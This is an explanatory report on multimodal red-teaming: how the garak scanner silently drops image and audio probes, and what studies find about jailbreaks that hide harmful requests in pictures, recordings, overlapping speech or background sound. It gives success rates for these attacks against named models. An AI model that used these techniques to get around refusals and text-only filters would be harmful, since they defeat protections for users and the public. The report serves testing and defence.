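# Multimodal safety probes that never run, and whether red-team reports disclose them

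## What does it mean for a safety probe to be silently skipped?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out which attacks make it misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers traditionally used it to learn what kinds of weakness a system has, but increasingly use it to produce a number that they compare across systems. Software now does much of this testing by sending a model thousands of prepared attacks, judging the replies and writing a report. Some of the software's tests may never run, but the finished report can look much the same as if they had. Tests that use pictures, sound or software tools are more likely to be skipped this way than text tests, because they place more demands on the machine and on the connection to the model.

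In a hypothetical case, a team is about to release a customer-service assistant built on a multimodal model, which accepts or produces more than one kind of input or output (each kind is a modality). Customers can type, speak or send a photograph. The team runs an open-source scanner on the assistant overnight. The scan finishes without an error, and the report shows good scores for several dozen kinds of attack. The scanner's catalogue also contains attacks hidden in pictures and attacks spoken aloud, but the scanner sent the assistant only text.

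In this scan the assistant is the target, meaning the model or application under test as the scanner reaches it through a particular connection. Each automated attack is a probe. *Vulnerability probes*, from NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak, describes each probe as a means of detecting a single kind of vulnerability, sometimes with thousands of prompts. Many probes are jailbreaks, which alter a request the model should refuse until the model complies, for instance by encoding it or adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". A detector is the program or model that judges whether the reply shows the failure. Chouldechova and colleagues call it a judge. The harness is the software that selects the probes, sends them to the target and collects the scores. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) call the connection to the target a "generator", and the tool's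 documentation still uses that word throughout.

The final result is usually an attack success rate, the share of scored attempts in which the attack produced the unwanted behaviour. If the team's scan scored 4,000 attempts and the detectors counted 80 successes, the rate is 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues treat such a rate as an estimate of a broader quantity, which they ask testers to define by specifying the attack goals, the conditions and what counts as success. On that view, the team's 2% is a reasonable estimate of how often these text attacks work. But the team wanted to know how the assistant would hold up against its customers, who can also speak and send photographs, and another 4,000 text attempts would not help answer that.

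### From selection to report

AudioAchillesHeel, a probe in garak's catalogue, is an example of a test that can be skipped. It uses a recording to try to make a model disregard its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. A short text accompanying the recording directs the model to the audio.

The harness first needs a list of probes to run. Testers can choose them by name or category. Otherwise they get the default, which in garak is every probe the developers have marked active. The developers have marked this probe inactive, so it doesn't run unless a tester requests it. A request can also fail because of a misspelling or because every probe in the requested group is inactive. garak's *run.spec selection grammar* distinguishes these two mistakes and provides for a stated reason when a selection is empty.

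Probes can also fail at the next stage, loading. AudioAchillesHeel needs two extra software packages, soundfile and librosa, which a machine with garak may lack. Other probes need data files. NVIDIA's project page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, explains that the developers keep larger files outside the main code, so a machine that cannot download them may have a probe without its data. Access keys, the secret strings that online services require, can also be missing. A team that forgets the key for the target will notice, because nothing works. A missing key for a second service that only a few probes or detectors use is easier to overlook, because the rest of the scan can still run.

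The harness can then check whether the connection supports the modalities this probe needs, which are sound and text. Each connection in garak declares the modalities it accepts and returns, and both default to text. A text-only connection therefore fails the check even if the model behind it can handle speech. On a mismatch, a harness can halt, print a warning or move on to the next probe.

A probe can fail during sending if the provider's server times out, rejects the file or drops the connection. A garak connection can return an empty value instead of a reply when the system behind it has failed and can't recover.

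Even if the target replies, the reply may not be scored. It may be in speech, and garak assesses only text output, although it can work with models that produce several modalities. A harness may also have no detector suited to the reply, which leaves it with a transcript but no verdict. According to garak's *Reporting*, the tool counts replies it cannot score in a separate category and leaves them out of the total. If that happens to every reply, the result is zero out of zero.

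In the last stage, reporting, garak adds a line of results each time a probe and a detector finish running together, and it writes errors to a separate log file. Probes generally leave less evidence the earlier they stop. A probe that stops at selection or loading never reaches a detector, so it adds no results line.

*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) documents the same effect in a neighbouring field. It examines twelve open-source scanners that use language models to look for security holes in code. One of them, which Evron helps maintain, skips files in test folders and records the number skipped in its results file. But it first ignores any file without a known extension, and it does not count those files even if they are in test folders. These scanners do not attack models, so only the mechanism is comparable, though Evron expects the findings on reliability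 to carry over to other harnesses built around language models.

### The outcomes a report should keep apart

A careful report separates seven outcomes. Computer-security auditors already have terms for most of them. The right-hand column gives the nearest term from the *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2011 for automated checks of computer settings.

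| Outcome | What happened | Nearest NIST status |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The attack ran and the detector found no unwanted behaviour | pass |
| Failed | The attack ran and worked | fail |
| Unscoreable | The target replied, but no detector could judge the reply | unknown |
| Error | A fault stopped the test before it was complete | error |
| Skipped with notice | The harness left the probe out, and the report names it and gives the reason | notchecked or notapplicable |
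| Skipped silently | The harness left out a relevant probe, and the report does not mention it | none |
| Never selected | The probe was not on the list for this run | notselected |

"Failed" here means that the target failed the probe. A probe that crashes is an "error", and a reader who confuses the two will mistake a broken test for a dangerous model. "Never selected" describes what the harness did, while "skipped silently" describes what a reader can find out, so both labels apply to a relevant probe that was never on the list and that the report doesn't mention.

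The NIST format has no status for a silent skip because its rules mostly prevent one. A results file must contain one result for every check the auditor selected, whatever happened to that check. NIST's *Technical Specification for SCAP Version 1.4* (2026), the current version of the broader standard, also requires a tool to record a check as "notchecked" when it cannot find the check's content. The format permits, but does not require, entries for checks that nobody selected.

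Tools for testing AI often have a shorter list. Microsoft's *Results and Reporting* gives four statuses for RAMPART, the company's framework for testing AI agents: safe, unsafe, undetermined and error. Every execution produces one of these, but there is no status for a test that never executes. Tools also differ in how they count results that are neither safe nor unsafe. Microsoft leaves errors out of the attack success rate but keeps undetermined results in the total, whereas garak drops replies that it could not score.

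To label a scanner's omissions fairly, Evron used two strict rules for what counts as notice. First, the notice must reach the person who uses the results, for example in the report itself, the exit status or a file that the tool's manual names as an output. Messages on the operator's screen and entries in an internal log do not count. Second, the notice must name the missing item, or give a count of skipped items that changed because of it and that a reader can trace back to it. A smaller total is not enough. By these rules, if the report on the team's scan covers 60 of the catalogue's 75 probes, it has not disclosed that the picture and sound probes were skipped.

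This standard is demanding, but Evron's rules suit the person who decides on the release, who works from the report and is seldom the engineer who saw the tool's warning. That engineer might object that the tool was not silent.

*When Errors Become Narratives (2026)*, a study of one language-model agent system in everyday operation, uses a narrower definition. It counts a failure as silent when an error signal existed in the system but never reached a human in a form they could act on. The study found at least 28 such cases across 22 incidents, and new forms kept appearing at a roughly constant rate while the operators added defences. This definition fits the missing package and the provider fault, but not a probe that the developers switched off by default, because nothing has gone wrong and there is no error signal.

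### When a skip is correct

Plenty of skips are harmless. Programmers who use pytest, a framework for testing Python software, routinely skip tests that don't apply, and pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* gives the example of a Windows-only test on a machine that runs another operating system. Skipping a picture probe is similarly harmless when the model accepts only text. Running it anyway would be worse, because the harness might send the accompanying text without the picture, and the detector would then score a reply to an attack that never took place.

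The same omission is a coverage gap, meaning an untested way for users to attack the target, when those users can send pictures. Whether they can depends on the product, which a harness usually cannot identify because it has only a text connection to the target. Over such a connection, the compatibility check returns the same result for a model that reads only text as for an assistant that receives customers' photographs all day. Even with the same model, skipping the picture probes is right for a help desk where people only type but leaves a gap for a phone app with a camera button.

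In NIST's vocabulary, "notapplicable" means that a check does not apply to the target, for example because the target lacks the feature in question, while "notchecked" means that the testing software did not evaluate the check. To choose between them, a tester must first find out what the target accepts. Pytest records both cases as skips, so a Windows test on a Linux machine gets the same result as a test whose required package is missing. It counts skips separately from passes, which some tools do not, but shows the reasons only if the user asks for them.

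### Three causes that look alike

The team in the invented case might have lost its picture and sound probes in any of three ways.

The tool's developers may have switched the probes off by default. Evron found similar cases among the code scanners. One shipped with documented queries that its scans never ran, and another contained a complete analyser that no supplied configuration turned on. Neither report mentioned the unused checks. A user who has read about a check in the manual has some reason to believe it ran.

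A probe may also be skipped without anyone deciding to skip it, because of the environment, meaning the machine, account and network used for the scan. The same command can cover more attacks on a colleague's laptop that has the audio packages installed. This makes scans harder to compare, since a change in the score may come from the laptop.

A probe may also be skipped because someone chose to limit the scope of the test. The team might have left speech testing to a specialist contractor, or had only one night and prioritized the attacks its customers were most likely to try. Such choices can be sound, and readers can judge them if the report states them. NIST's "notselected" label isn't enough, because it covers both probes the tester rejected and probes the tester had never heard of. The format addresses this with a separate file where an auditor can record each departure from the standard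 list.

Depending on the cause, the remedy is to change a setting, repair an installation, or debate whether the reason for skipping the probe was good enough. All three causes leave the same gap in the report. The gap also appears if the developer did test speech, perhaps with other software, but did not publish the result. A missing row therefore shows only that the report contains no result. Finding out whether the probe ran requires checking the run's configuration and logs and asking the people who carried it out.

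## What do image and audio attacks find that text tests miss?

Skipping an image or audio probe matters little if it would only have confirmed the text results, but much more if the model refuses a written request and complies when the same request arrives as a photograph or recording. Researchers have found models that do this, and also models that resist image attacks better than text attacks. The research so far suggests that the customer-service team's 2% score in text does not predict how the assistant would handle speech or photographs.

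### Why safety training on text may not carry over

Most multimodal models use a separate component, an encoder, to convert pictures and sound into numbers that the language model can use alongside those for words. Developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests partly by rewarding the kinds of reply that human raters prefer. If nearly all the rated conversations are in writing, the model may learn to recognise dangerous wording. The same request in a picture reaches the language model as different numbers, so the model may not treat it the same way.

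In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) attribute much of models' vulnerability to image and audio attacks to the training data. They argue that developers built safety training around text, and that even slightly altered pictures and recordings fall outside what it covered.

Many products also have a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. A filter that reads only text can check the harmless sentence typed next to a picture but not a harmful request inside the picture. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the weakness they found in audio to text-only filters, which they say are the norm among providers.

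In image and audio tests, poor perception can also be mistaken for good safety training. A model that misreads a harmful request in a photograph will probably give a useless answer, which many judges would count as safe. This accidental protection may disappear when the developer improves the model's vision.

Outside researchers can seldom tell these explanations apart, because they can reach most commercial models only through the provider's API. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Same Model, Different Weakness* that they could not see the training data or the filters through this kind of access. The experiments measure how often an attack works, but the reasons remain largely open to debate.

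### Harmful requests inside pictures

FigStep, an attack that Gong and colleagues published in 2023, puts a harmful request in an image of text and pairs it with a harmless typed message. It requires no access to the model's internals, and one of garak's image probes builds on this research. According to Kumar and colleagues, FigStep worked well against open models of the time, such as LLaVA-1.5, and succeeded 36% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4V, which had a detector for text in images. A revised attack, FigStep-Pro, evaded the detector and raised the rate to 70%, so filters that read text in images don't fully stop such attacks.

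Kumar and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tried both versions on newer models in 2025. They prepared 1,900 prompts, of which 190 were text, 570 were pictures and 1,140 were recordings. Some asked for help with general harms such as crime, weapons or self-harm, and others concerned child sexual exploitation or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. They tested the pictures on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Z.ai's GLM-4.5V, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, judged the replies.

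The requests almost never worked in plain text. When they were presented as FigStep-Pro images, the Llama 4 models gave unacceptable answers to up to 89% of the CBRN prompts. Each attack used only 100 CBRN prompts, but the increase is far too large to be chance.

The 89% is the highest result in the image tests. On general harms, FigStep-Pro peaked at 40.8%, and on child exploitation the picture attacks reached only 3% to 9% against the Llama 4 models. GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o did much better, with peaks of 17% to 24% on CBRN topics. Across all subjects and all four methods, including one that used plain text, Llama 4 Scout failed on 305 of 760 prompts (40%). In about half of those failures, it gave the instructions with a warning.

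The choice of pictures also pushed the rates up. Kumar and colleagues took their general-harm prompts from existing collections and dropped pictures that contained no writing, because those had worked poorly on the models they were testing. Their results are good evidence that disguised writing can defeat these models, but a poor guide to how often harmful pictures in general would.

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested harmful requests with hardly any disguise. They took the requests from a public collection, translated them from English into six other languages, and sent each one either as typed text or as a picture of a single line of black type on white. They used three random samples of 140 requests and three models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average attack success rates (%) for five of the seven languages, with typed text before the arrow and the picture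 after it.

| Model | English | Spanish | Czech | Slovenian | Valencian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 → 5 | 1 → 10 | 1 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 1 → 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11 → 4 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 19 | 5 → 22 | 3 → 6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 22 | 9 → 29 | 5 → 16 |

In English, sending requests as pictures instead of typed text made little difference to two of the models and made Llama 4 Scout safer. In Czech and Slovenian, it raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 13 percentage points for every model. GPT-4.1-mini gave harmful answers to 2% of typed Slovenian requests, 5% of English pictures and 21% of Slovenian pictures. A tester who checked only the first two conditions would have expected few harmful answers in the third.

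This pattern fits the idea that models get the least safety training on requests that combine an unusual language with an unusual kind of input. Derner and Batistič machine-translated the requests and only spot-checked the results, so some translations may be clumsy. But the typed and pictured versions used the same translations, so poor translation alone would not explain the difference between them.

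### Harmful requests in sound

The garak probe AudioAchillesHeel is named after *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, a 2024 paper by Hao Yang, Lizhen Qu and others that was one of the early studies of attacks through speech. Yang and colleagues, a separate group despite the shared surname, have since run a speech attack from that paper on newer models. Of 246 recordings, 57 succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni (23%), 33 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (13%) and 22 against Qwen3-Omni (9%). The attack still works on some recordings, but a probe based on it may make a current model look safer with audio than it is.

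Kumar and colleagues got much higher success rates from simple recordings. They used software to read their prompts aloud and sent the recordings to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o. Plain speech almost never worked in most categories, but on CBRN topics it worked 19% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% of the time against GPT-4o. Ordinary sound effects raised the CBRN rate to 74% for GPT-4o and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On general harms, most alterations still worked less than 10% of the time. On child exploitation, one alteration worked with 19 of 30 prompts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the rates for the other two models stayed below 25%.

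Kumar and colleagues contrast these figures with a 0% success rate in text, but that comparison is weaker than it looks. They report text results only for the four models that received pictures, and none for the Gemini models. For GPT-4o, the text result comes from a version released in August 2024 and the audio result from a preview version released that October. The paper also describes Llama 4 as robust to audio, although Llama 4 received only text and pictures. The effect of altering the recordings is better supported, because the same audio models received both the plain and altered versions. A harness that only reads its text prompts aloud, without altering the recordings, could miss most of the successful attacks.

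SACRED-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, is a set of 2,481 audio tests that play the model more than one voice or sound. In 400 of them, harmful speech overlaps with harmless speech. In 1,364, a harmless speaker talks over background sound from violent, criminal or adult videos. In the other 717, two people discuss something harmful, and the model gets a typed question about what they said that looks innocent by itself. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% of the tests with overlapping speech, 89% of those with background sound and 64% of those with dialogues. Yang and colleagues report an overall rate of 66.75%, but weighting the three rates by the number of tests gives about 73%.

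Most of these tests measure whether a model detects harmful content, not whether it gives dangerous help, which is what people usually mean by a jailbreak. In the tests with overlapping speech and background sound, the researchers ask the model something like whether the recording is suitable for a five-year-old, and they count the attack as a success if the model approves. Qwen2-Audio, an older open model, approved all the harmful recordings and raised a false alarm on only 1.25% of 400 harmless ones, as would a model that approved nearly everything. This failure matters much more in an app that screens audio for children than in a customer help desk.

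The dialogue tests come closer to ordinary misuse. Yang and colleagues count 64% of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro as successful. It gave a useful answer to the harmful question in 55% of the dialogues and misunderstood the question in the other 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the replies, but its verdicts agreed with a human's 91% of the time in a check on 50 dialogues.

Yang and colleagues also compared text and sound directly on the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. A plain harmful instruction worked 58% of the time in text and 65% of the time in speech. The dialogue with its innocent-looking question worked 79% of the time. A text test would have shown that this model had a serious problem, but would have understated the dialogue attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

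The same group built a filter, SALMONN-Guard, that processes audio as well as text. It cut the success rates to between 5% and 14%, depending on the type of attack. The researchers had trained it on those same three types, so its results on unfamiliar attacks are more informative. It stopped all 246 recordings based on the 2024 attack and 97% of another set of edited recordings. This is the best evidence in the audio research that text-only filters are part of the problem, since a filter that processed the audio caught most of what the models had let through.

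### When text attacks work better

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, found that pictures hindered the attacker, contrary to what they had expected. At Appen, a company that supplies training data and human ratings for AI, they had 26 experienced red teamers devise 363 attacks and write each one twice, once in text alone and once with a picture. Both versions used the same strategy, such as role play or an instruction not to refuse. The researchers sent all 726 prompts to four models and collected 2,904 replies. Seventeen trained raters, who weren't told the model or the type of prompt, scored the replies for harm on a five-point scale, giving 47,408 ratings in all.

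Text prompts drew harmful replies slightly more often, and the difference remained after a statistical analysis accounted for variation among raters and prompts. Ford and colleagues later published the rates for each type of prompt and repeated the experiment with a newer model from each developer. The table shows attack success rates in English.

| Model | Text only | Text with a picture |
|---|---|---|
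| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% |

The first four rows come from the original experiment and the last four from the repeat. Different panels of raters scored the two sets, so the table is better for comparing text with pictures than for comparing old models with new. Among the older models, text attacks worked better overall, largely because GPT-4o was more than three times as vulnerable to text as to pictures. Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to pictures. Among the newer models the difference has mostly disappeared, and only Pixtral Large was clearly more vulnerable to text in English.

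Ford and colleagues also had native speakers translate the prompts into Mexican Spanish. Across both languages, text prompts succeeded 26.0% of the time and picture prompts 24.4%, with no credible overall difference in the statistical model. Role play was less effective in Spanish than in English, while prompts that paired a harmful picture with a harmless caption were more effective. Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. Ford and colleagues conclude that models resist persuasive wording and harmful pictures by different mechanisms. Their results are compatible with that, but they rest on translated prompts and on separate panels of nine raters for each language, and the researchers could not look inside the models.

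Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in the same direction in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, which also covers six other models. Their text test applied 30 kinds of attack to 100 harmful requests, and their picture test used 8,138 prompts from three public collections of attacks. An open safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, judged the replies in both tests. All five chat models they tested gave safe replies more often to picture attacks than to text attacks. GPT-5.2 gave safe replies to 54% of the text attacks and 97% of the picture attacks. Doubao 1.8, the weakest model in both tests, gave safe replies to 31% and 59%.

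The text attacks had an advantage, however, because several of them adjusted each message in response to the model's last reply, while the picture prompts were all fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues found that the adaptive text attacks worked much more reliably than fixed templates. They left out adaptive picture attacks because generating the images takes too long and gives unstable results.

One of the three picture collections, VLJailbreakBench, contains prompts that other AI models had refined over several rounds of dialogue. On that collection alone, the gap between text and pictures narrows for four of the five models. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast it disappears, with 46% of replies safe in both tests. The exception is GPT-5.2, which resisted the refined prompts as well as the other prompts. Weaker attacks therefore seem to explain much of the apparent safety of pictures in this study, though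 perhaps not for GPT-5.2.

Ma and colleagues also tested harmful requests without any attack, and neither text requests nor requests with pictures were consistently safer. Gemini 3 Pro replied safely to 88% of the text requests and 83% of those with pictures, while Doubao 1.8 replied safely to 82% and 72%. The other three models did slightly better with pictures. The two sets contained different requests, so small gaps mean little.

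The harm can also be in an image the model produces. Ma and colleagues tested two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, with written prompts designed to obtain forbidden images. In the hate category, the stronger of two attacks produced harmful images for 84 of 100 prompts on Seedream 4.5 and 33 on Nano Banana Pro. The weaker attack produced them for 23 and 4, respectively. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, judged the images. A text-only harness could have sent every prompt, but it could not have scored any of the resulting images.

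### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because the same models gave conflicting results in different tests. Van Doren and Ford found GPT-4o much more vulnerable to text than to pictures, while Kumar and colleagues found it more vulnerable to pictures. Llama 4 Scout became safer when Derner and Batistič put English requests into plain pictures, yet FigStep-Pro pictures on CBRN topics defeated it at least 85% of the time. The tests used different judges and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, but the attacks differed far more.

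In the experiments with the widest gaps, the type of input that had worse safety results also received the more elaborate attack. Kumar and colleagues compared their original text prompts with pictures and recordings that had an added disguise. Ma and colleagues compared fixed pictures with adaptive text conversations.

When researchers tried to put equal effort into text and non-text attacks, the gaps in English were mostly much smaller. Derner and Batistič, for instance, also tested typed requests and pictures with a standard jailbreak instruction added to each. In English, using pictures instead of text changed the success rate from 1% to 2% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 21% to 14% for Llama 4 Scout, and left it at 5% for Qwen2-VL. In Slovenian, pictures still raised the rate by at least 12 percentage points for every model, so the effect of language is hard to attribute to unequal attacks.

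The position of the harmful content matters too. In 211 of Van Doren and Ford's 363 picture prompts, the harmful request was in the typed text, where a text filter or a model trained to recognise dangerous wording could still catch it, and the picture was innocuous. Only 89 prompts moved the words into the picture, and 63 combined a harmful picture with a harmless caption. Kumar and colleagues hid part or all of the request in every picture. Their experiment tests whether a picture can conceal a request, whereas Van Doren and Ford's average mainly reflects results for typed requests accompanied by an innocuous picture.

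Some of the pictures in the Appen experiment may also have made the attack harder. In one pair of prompts, the user asks for a pop singer's home address. The text version names the singer, but the image version shows a photograph, so the model would have to identify the singer before it could give a harmful answer. If it fails to do so, its reply looks safe. Such difficulties could explain part of GPT-4o's low rate with pictures, but the published results don't include enough detail to check.

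A prompt's topic can affect the result as much as the attack method does. Kumar and colleagues' most striking figures are for CBRN topics, and their rates for general harms are far lower. Van Doren and Ford covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. In the later experiment, Ford and colleagues found that the prompt explained more of the variation in results than the model did. An average over a few hundred prompts therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers included.

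Differences in judging probably explain how high the success rates are better than they explain whether text or image attacks succeed more often. Ford and colleagues count an attack as successful if a rater gives the reply anything above "not at all harmful", so even mild harm qualifies. Automated judges that must choose between acceptable and unacceptable may let such replies pass. But each team generally applied the same standard to text and images, so a strict or lenient judge would tend to move both rates together. In the audio tests, however, the definition of success changes with the type of attack. SACRED-Bench counts it as a failure when a model misunderstands a dialogue, while many other tests would count the same reply as safe.

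Attack strength, subject matter and the position of the harmful content together seem to explain why most of the findings differ. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by giving the same models equally strong, adaptive attacks in text, images and audio, and scoring the results with a single judge. Until someone does, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that multimodal prompts are more or less dangerous than text.

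### What this means for a text-only scan

A tester could not infer a particular model's score on picture attacks from its score on text attacks, even if the two kinds of attack were equally dangerous on average. In the Appen experiment, text attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus, 30% and 32%, but attacks with pictures succeeded 8% and 45% of the time. A buyer who saw only the text results would have thought the two models about equally safe and missed a large difference that matters if the product accepts photographs. Rankings can also change. Among the five chat models that Ma and colleagues tested, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked second against text attacks and Qwen3-VL fourth, but they swapped places against pictures.

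The team with the 2% text score therefore can't reliably estimate the missing results. Assuming that photographs are as safe as text could hide a serious weakness, and adding a fixed penalty for untested inputs would wrongly mark down a model like GPT-5.2. The published rates also can't replace testing the team's current model, because the newest models in these studies were already available in January 2026.

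Running one picture probe would help, but less than the team might hope, because a model's results can vary widely between test sets. Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe replies to 85% of the prompts in one picture collection and 46% in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted 87% of the recordings based on the 2024 speech attack, but complied with more than half of the harmful dialogues. A report that only lists "image" or "audio" as tested leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the score. If the assistant has customers in Ljubljana, the reader would also want to know whether any of the pictures contained Slovenian text.

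## How does the scanner garak come to leave out image and audio probes?

The scanner garak includes image and audio probes, but a default scan runs none of them. Garak is the best-documented case of how such probes drop out because NVIDIA publishes its code and detailed reference pages. The probes can drop out at selection, at loading or at the modality check, and those that pass one step may still drop out at the next.

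NVIDIA counts more than 190 probes in garak, whose current release as of December 2026 is version 0.18.0. The image probes are FigStepFull and a reduced version, FigStep, both in the visual_jailbreak family. The audio family contains only AudioAchillesHeel.

### Selection

The garak reference lists both FigStep image probes and the audio probe AudioAchillesHeel as inactive, so a default scan leaves out all three even if the target accepts images and audio.

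The active setting is separate from garak's ranking of probes by importance, in which tier 1 is the highest. Both FigStep probes are in tier 2, along with many of the attacks that run by default. AudioAchillesHeel is in tier 9, with some old text jailbreaks and two dummy probes for testing garak itself.

Many text probes are also off by default. In its table of the garak probes in version 25.9 of Auditor, its testing service built on garak, NVIDIA marks 76 of the 156 as defaults. But most families of text attacks have at least one default probe, so a default scan still samples them, while it includes no image or audio probes.

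A tester can request more probes with the `--spec` option. NVIDIA's project page gives the example `--spec probes.encoding`, which runs the family of attacks that encode a harmful request. The same page lists visual_jailbreak and audio among its sample families, so a reader might well try `--spec probes.audio`. That request selects nothing because, according to the garak configuration guide, a family name selects only the family's active probes, and the audio family has none.

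Current versions of garak list such a family among "known-but-empty" requests. If the tester asked for nothing else, garak also records why the selection is empty.

A mixed request, such as `probes.encoding,probes.audio`, is riskier. The encoding probes keep the selection from being empty, so garak doesn't report an empty selection. The audio family still goes on the known-but-empty list, but that list is an internal data field, which the tester sees only if garak prints it. A tester who sees dozens of encoding attacks run has little reason to suspect that no audio probes ran.

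Users can run an inactive probe by giving its full name, as in `--spec probes.audio.AudioAchillesHeel`. One of NVIDIA's own examples does this to run only Dan_11_0, an old jailbreak that the Auditor table does not mark as a default. If a probe's name is misspelled, the `--skip_unknown` option in the garak command reference lets the scan continue without it.

The tester may also not have chosen all the probe settings. garak takes its settings from five places, in order of priority: the command line, a configuration file named on the command line, a site-wide file on the machine, garak's built-in configuration, and the defaults in the code of each plugin (an interchangeable part of garak, such as a probe, detector or connection). A colleague could have left a site-wide file that limits scans to certain probes, and the tester's command would not show it.

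### Three descriptions of a default scan

NVIDIA's pages are inconsistent about what a default scan covers. According to garak's *Getting Started*, garak "runs all the probes on the model" unless the user limits them. According to the project page for version 0.18.0, it runs only the active probes. *Selecting Probes*, written for NVIDIA's wider AI platform, defines the setting "all" as every probe in the garak library, and a family name as every probe in that family.

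The project page is almost certainly right. It describes the current release, and the active setting would have little purpose if default scans ignored it. The configuration guide also shows that garak's default probe selection was "all" in May 2026, so in practice choosing "all" ran the same probes as the default scan.

Even for text attacks, a family can contain many more probes than garak runs by default. *Selecting Probes* uses the example of latentinjection, a family of attacks that hide instructions in documents such as a CV or a report. The Auditor table lists 17 probes in that family and marks nine as defaults. A tester who typed the family name would expect all 17 to run, but under the rule in the configuration guide only the nine defaults would. The visual_jailbreak family has two probes, and neither would run because neither is a default.

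Some of the confusion probably comes from outdated documentation. *Selecting Probes* says testers cannot exclude a probe from a selection, but the current grammar lets them do so with a minus sign. The "stable" copy of the garak command reference dates from May 2026 and describes a pre-release of version 0.15.1, in which testers chose probes with `--probes`. The "latest" copy, from October, describes a pre-release of 0.17.2, which uses `--spec` instead. Neither matches 0.18.0 exactly. The command `garak --plugin_info probes.audio.AudioAchillesHeel` prints the probe's settings in the tester's installed version, including whether the probe is active.

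### Loading

AudioAchillesHeel can fail to load even when a tester names it in full, because it needs soundfile and librosa, which are not part of garak's standard installation. A plugin lists such packages in a field called extra_dependency_names. According to the garak guide for developers, the plugin loader then imports them and attaches them to the plugin.

garak does the import only when it creates the probe for use. garak's *plugins* advises developers to do as little as possible before then, because even listing probes requires opening every family's code. A probe can therefore appear in the list on a machine that cannot run it.

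The loading function has an option called break_on_fail, which is on by default and makes the function raise an exception, Python's signal that something has gone wrong. An exception normally ends a program unless other code catches it, and the harness's loading code catches this one. A maintainer quoted that code in early 2025 while reviewing an *experimental feature*, a new kind of scan that another developer, with the username leondz, had proposed in 2024. When loading fails, the code prints a message on the console where the tester started the scan and writes a warning to the log. The scan then continues without the probe that needed the missing package.

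When a probe fails to load, the console message gives its name but not the reason. The log message begins "failed to load probe" and then gives the exception where a reader would expect the name. Someone reading the log might learn that soundfile was missing but have to work out which probe needed it. Later releases may have changed the wording.

The console message is also easy to miss. The default harness runs probes in name order, according to the garak reference, so in a broad scan the message for "audio" appears near the beginning, and hours of progress bars can follow it.

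garak is much stricter about the target. If a hosted model needs an access key and the tester has not set one, garak stops the scan and reports which variable is missing. That makes sense, since a scan without a target is useless and a scan without one probe is not. But it means that an overnight run can survive exactly the kind of fault that removes a whole modality.

FigStep lists no extra packages, but it needs images. Its code refers to a text file of image filenames, and its list of prompts starts out empty. The images are probably among the larger files that a machine has to download separately, so a missing internet connection could stop the image probes too.

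### The modality check

A loaded probe must also match the inputs that the connection declares, which by default are only text. Both FigStep probes need text and an image, and AudioAchillesHeel needs text and audio.

The table covers garak's connections to two large sources of models. NIM is NVIDIA's system for packaging and hosting models, and Hugging Face is a public library of models that testers can download or use online. The connections in the last row have no declared modality of their own, so the text default applies.

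| Connection | Declared inputs | Image probes fit? | Audio probe fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIM: NVMultimodal | text, image, audio | yes | yes |
| NIM: Vision | text, image | yes | no |
| Hugging Face: LLaVA | text, image | yes | no |
| Hugging Face: Pipeline, Model, InferenceAPI, InferenceEndpoint | none (text by default) | no | no |

NIM also has an ordinary chat connection, but the garak reference lists no declaration of input types for it. NVIDIA's example model for the NVMultimodal connection is Microsoft's phi-4-multimodal-instruct, which accepts pictures and sound. If the chat connection keeps the text default, garak would leave out all three probes when a tester used that connection to reach the model.

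The tester cannot fix this by editing a configuration file. The configuration guide lists modality and the active setting among a plugin's fixed properties, which users are not meant to change. To send images, the tester has to choose a connection that declares support for them or write a new one.

The customer-service team from the earlier example would probably have to write one. Garak users can test an in-house product by describing its web address and message format in a short file, and the examples in the configuration guide put each prompt into a single text field. That is enough to start a scan in a few minutes, but it leaves no field for an image.

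### Loose and strict matching

The harness's setting for this check, strict_modality_match, is off by default. Turning it on probably makes garak skip more tests, although the name suggests that garak would become less tolerant of missing ones.

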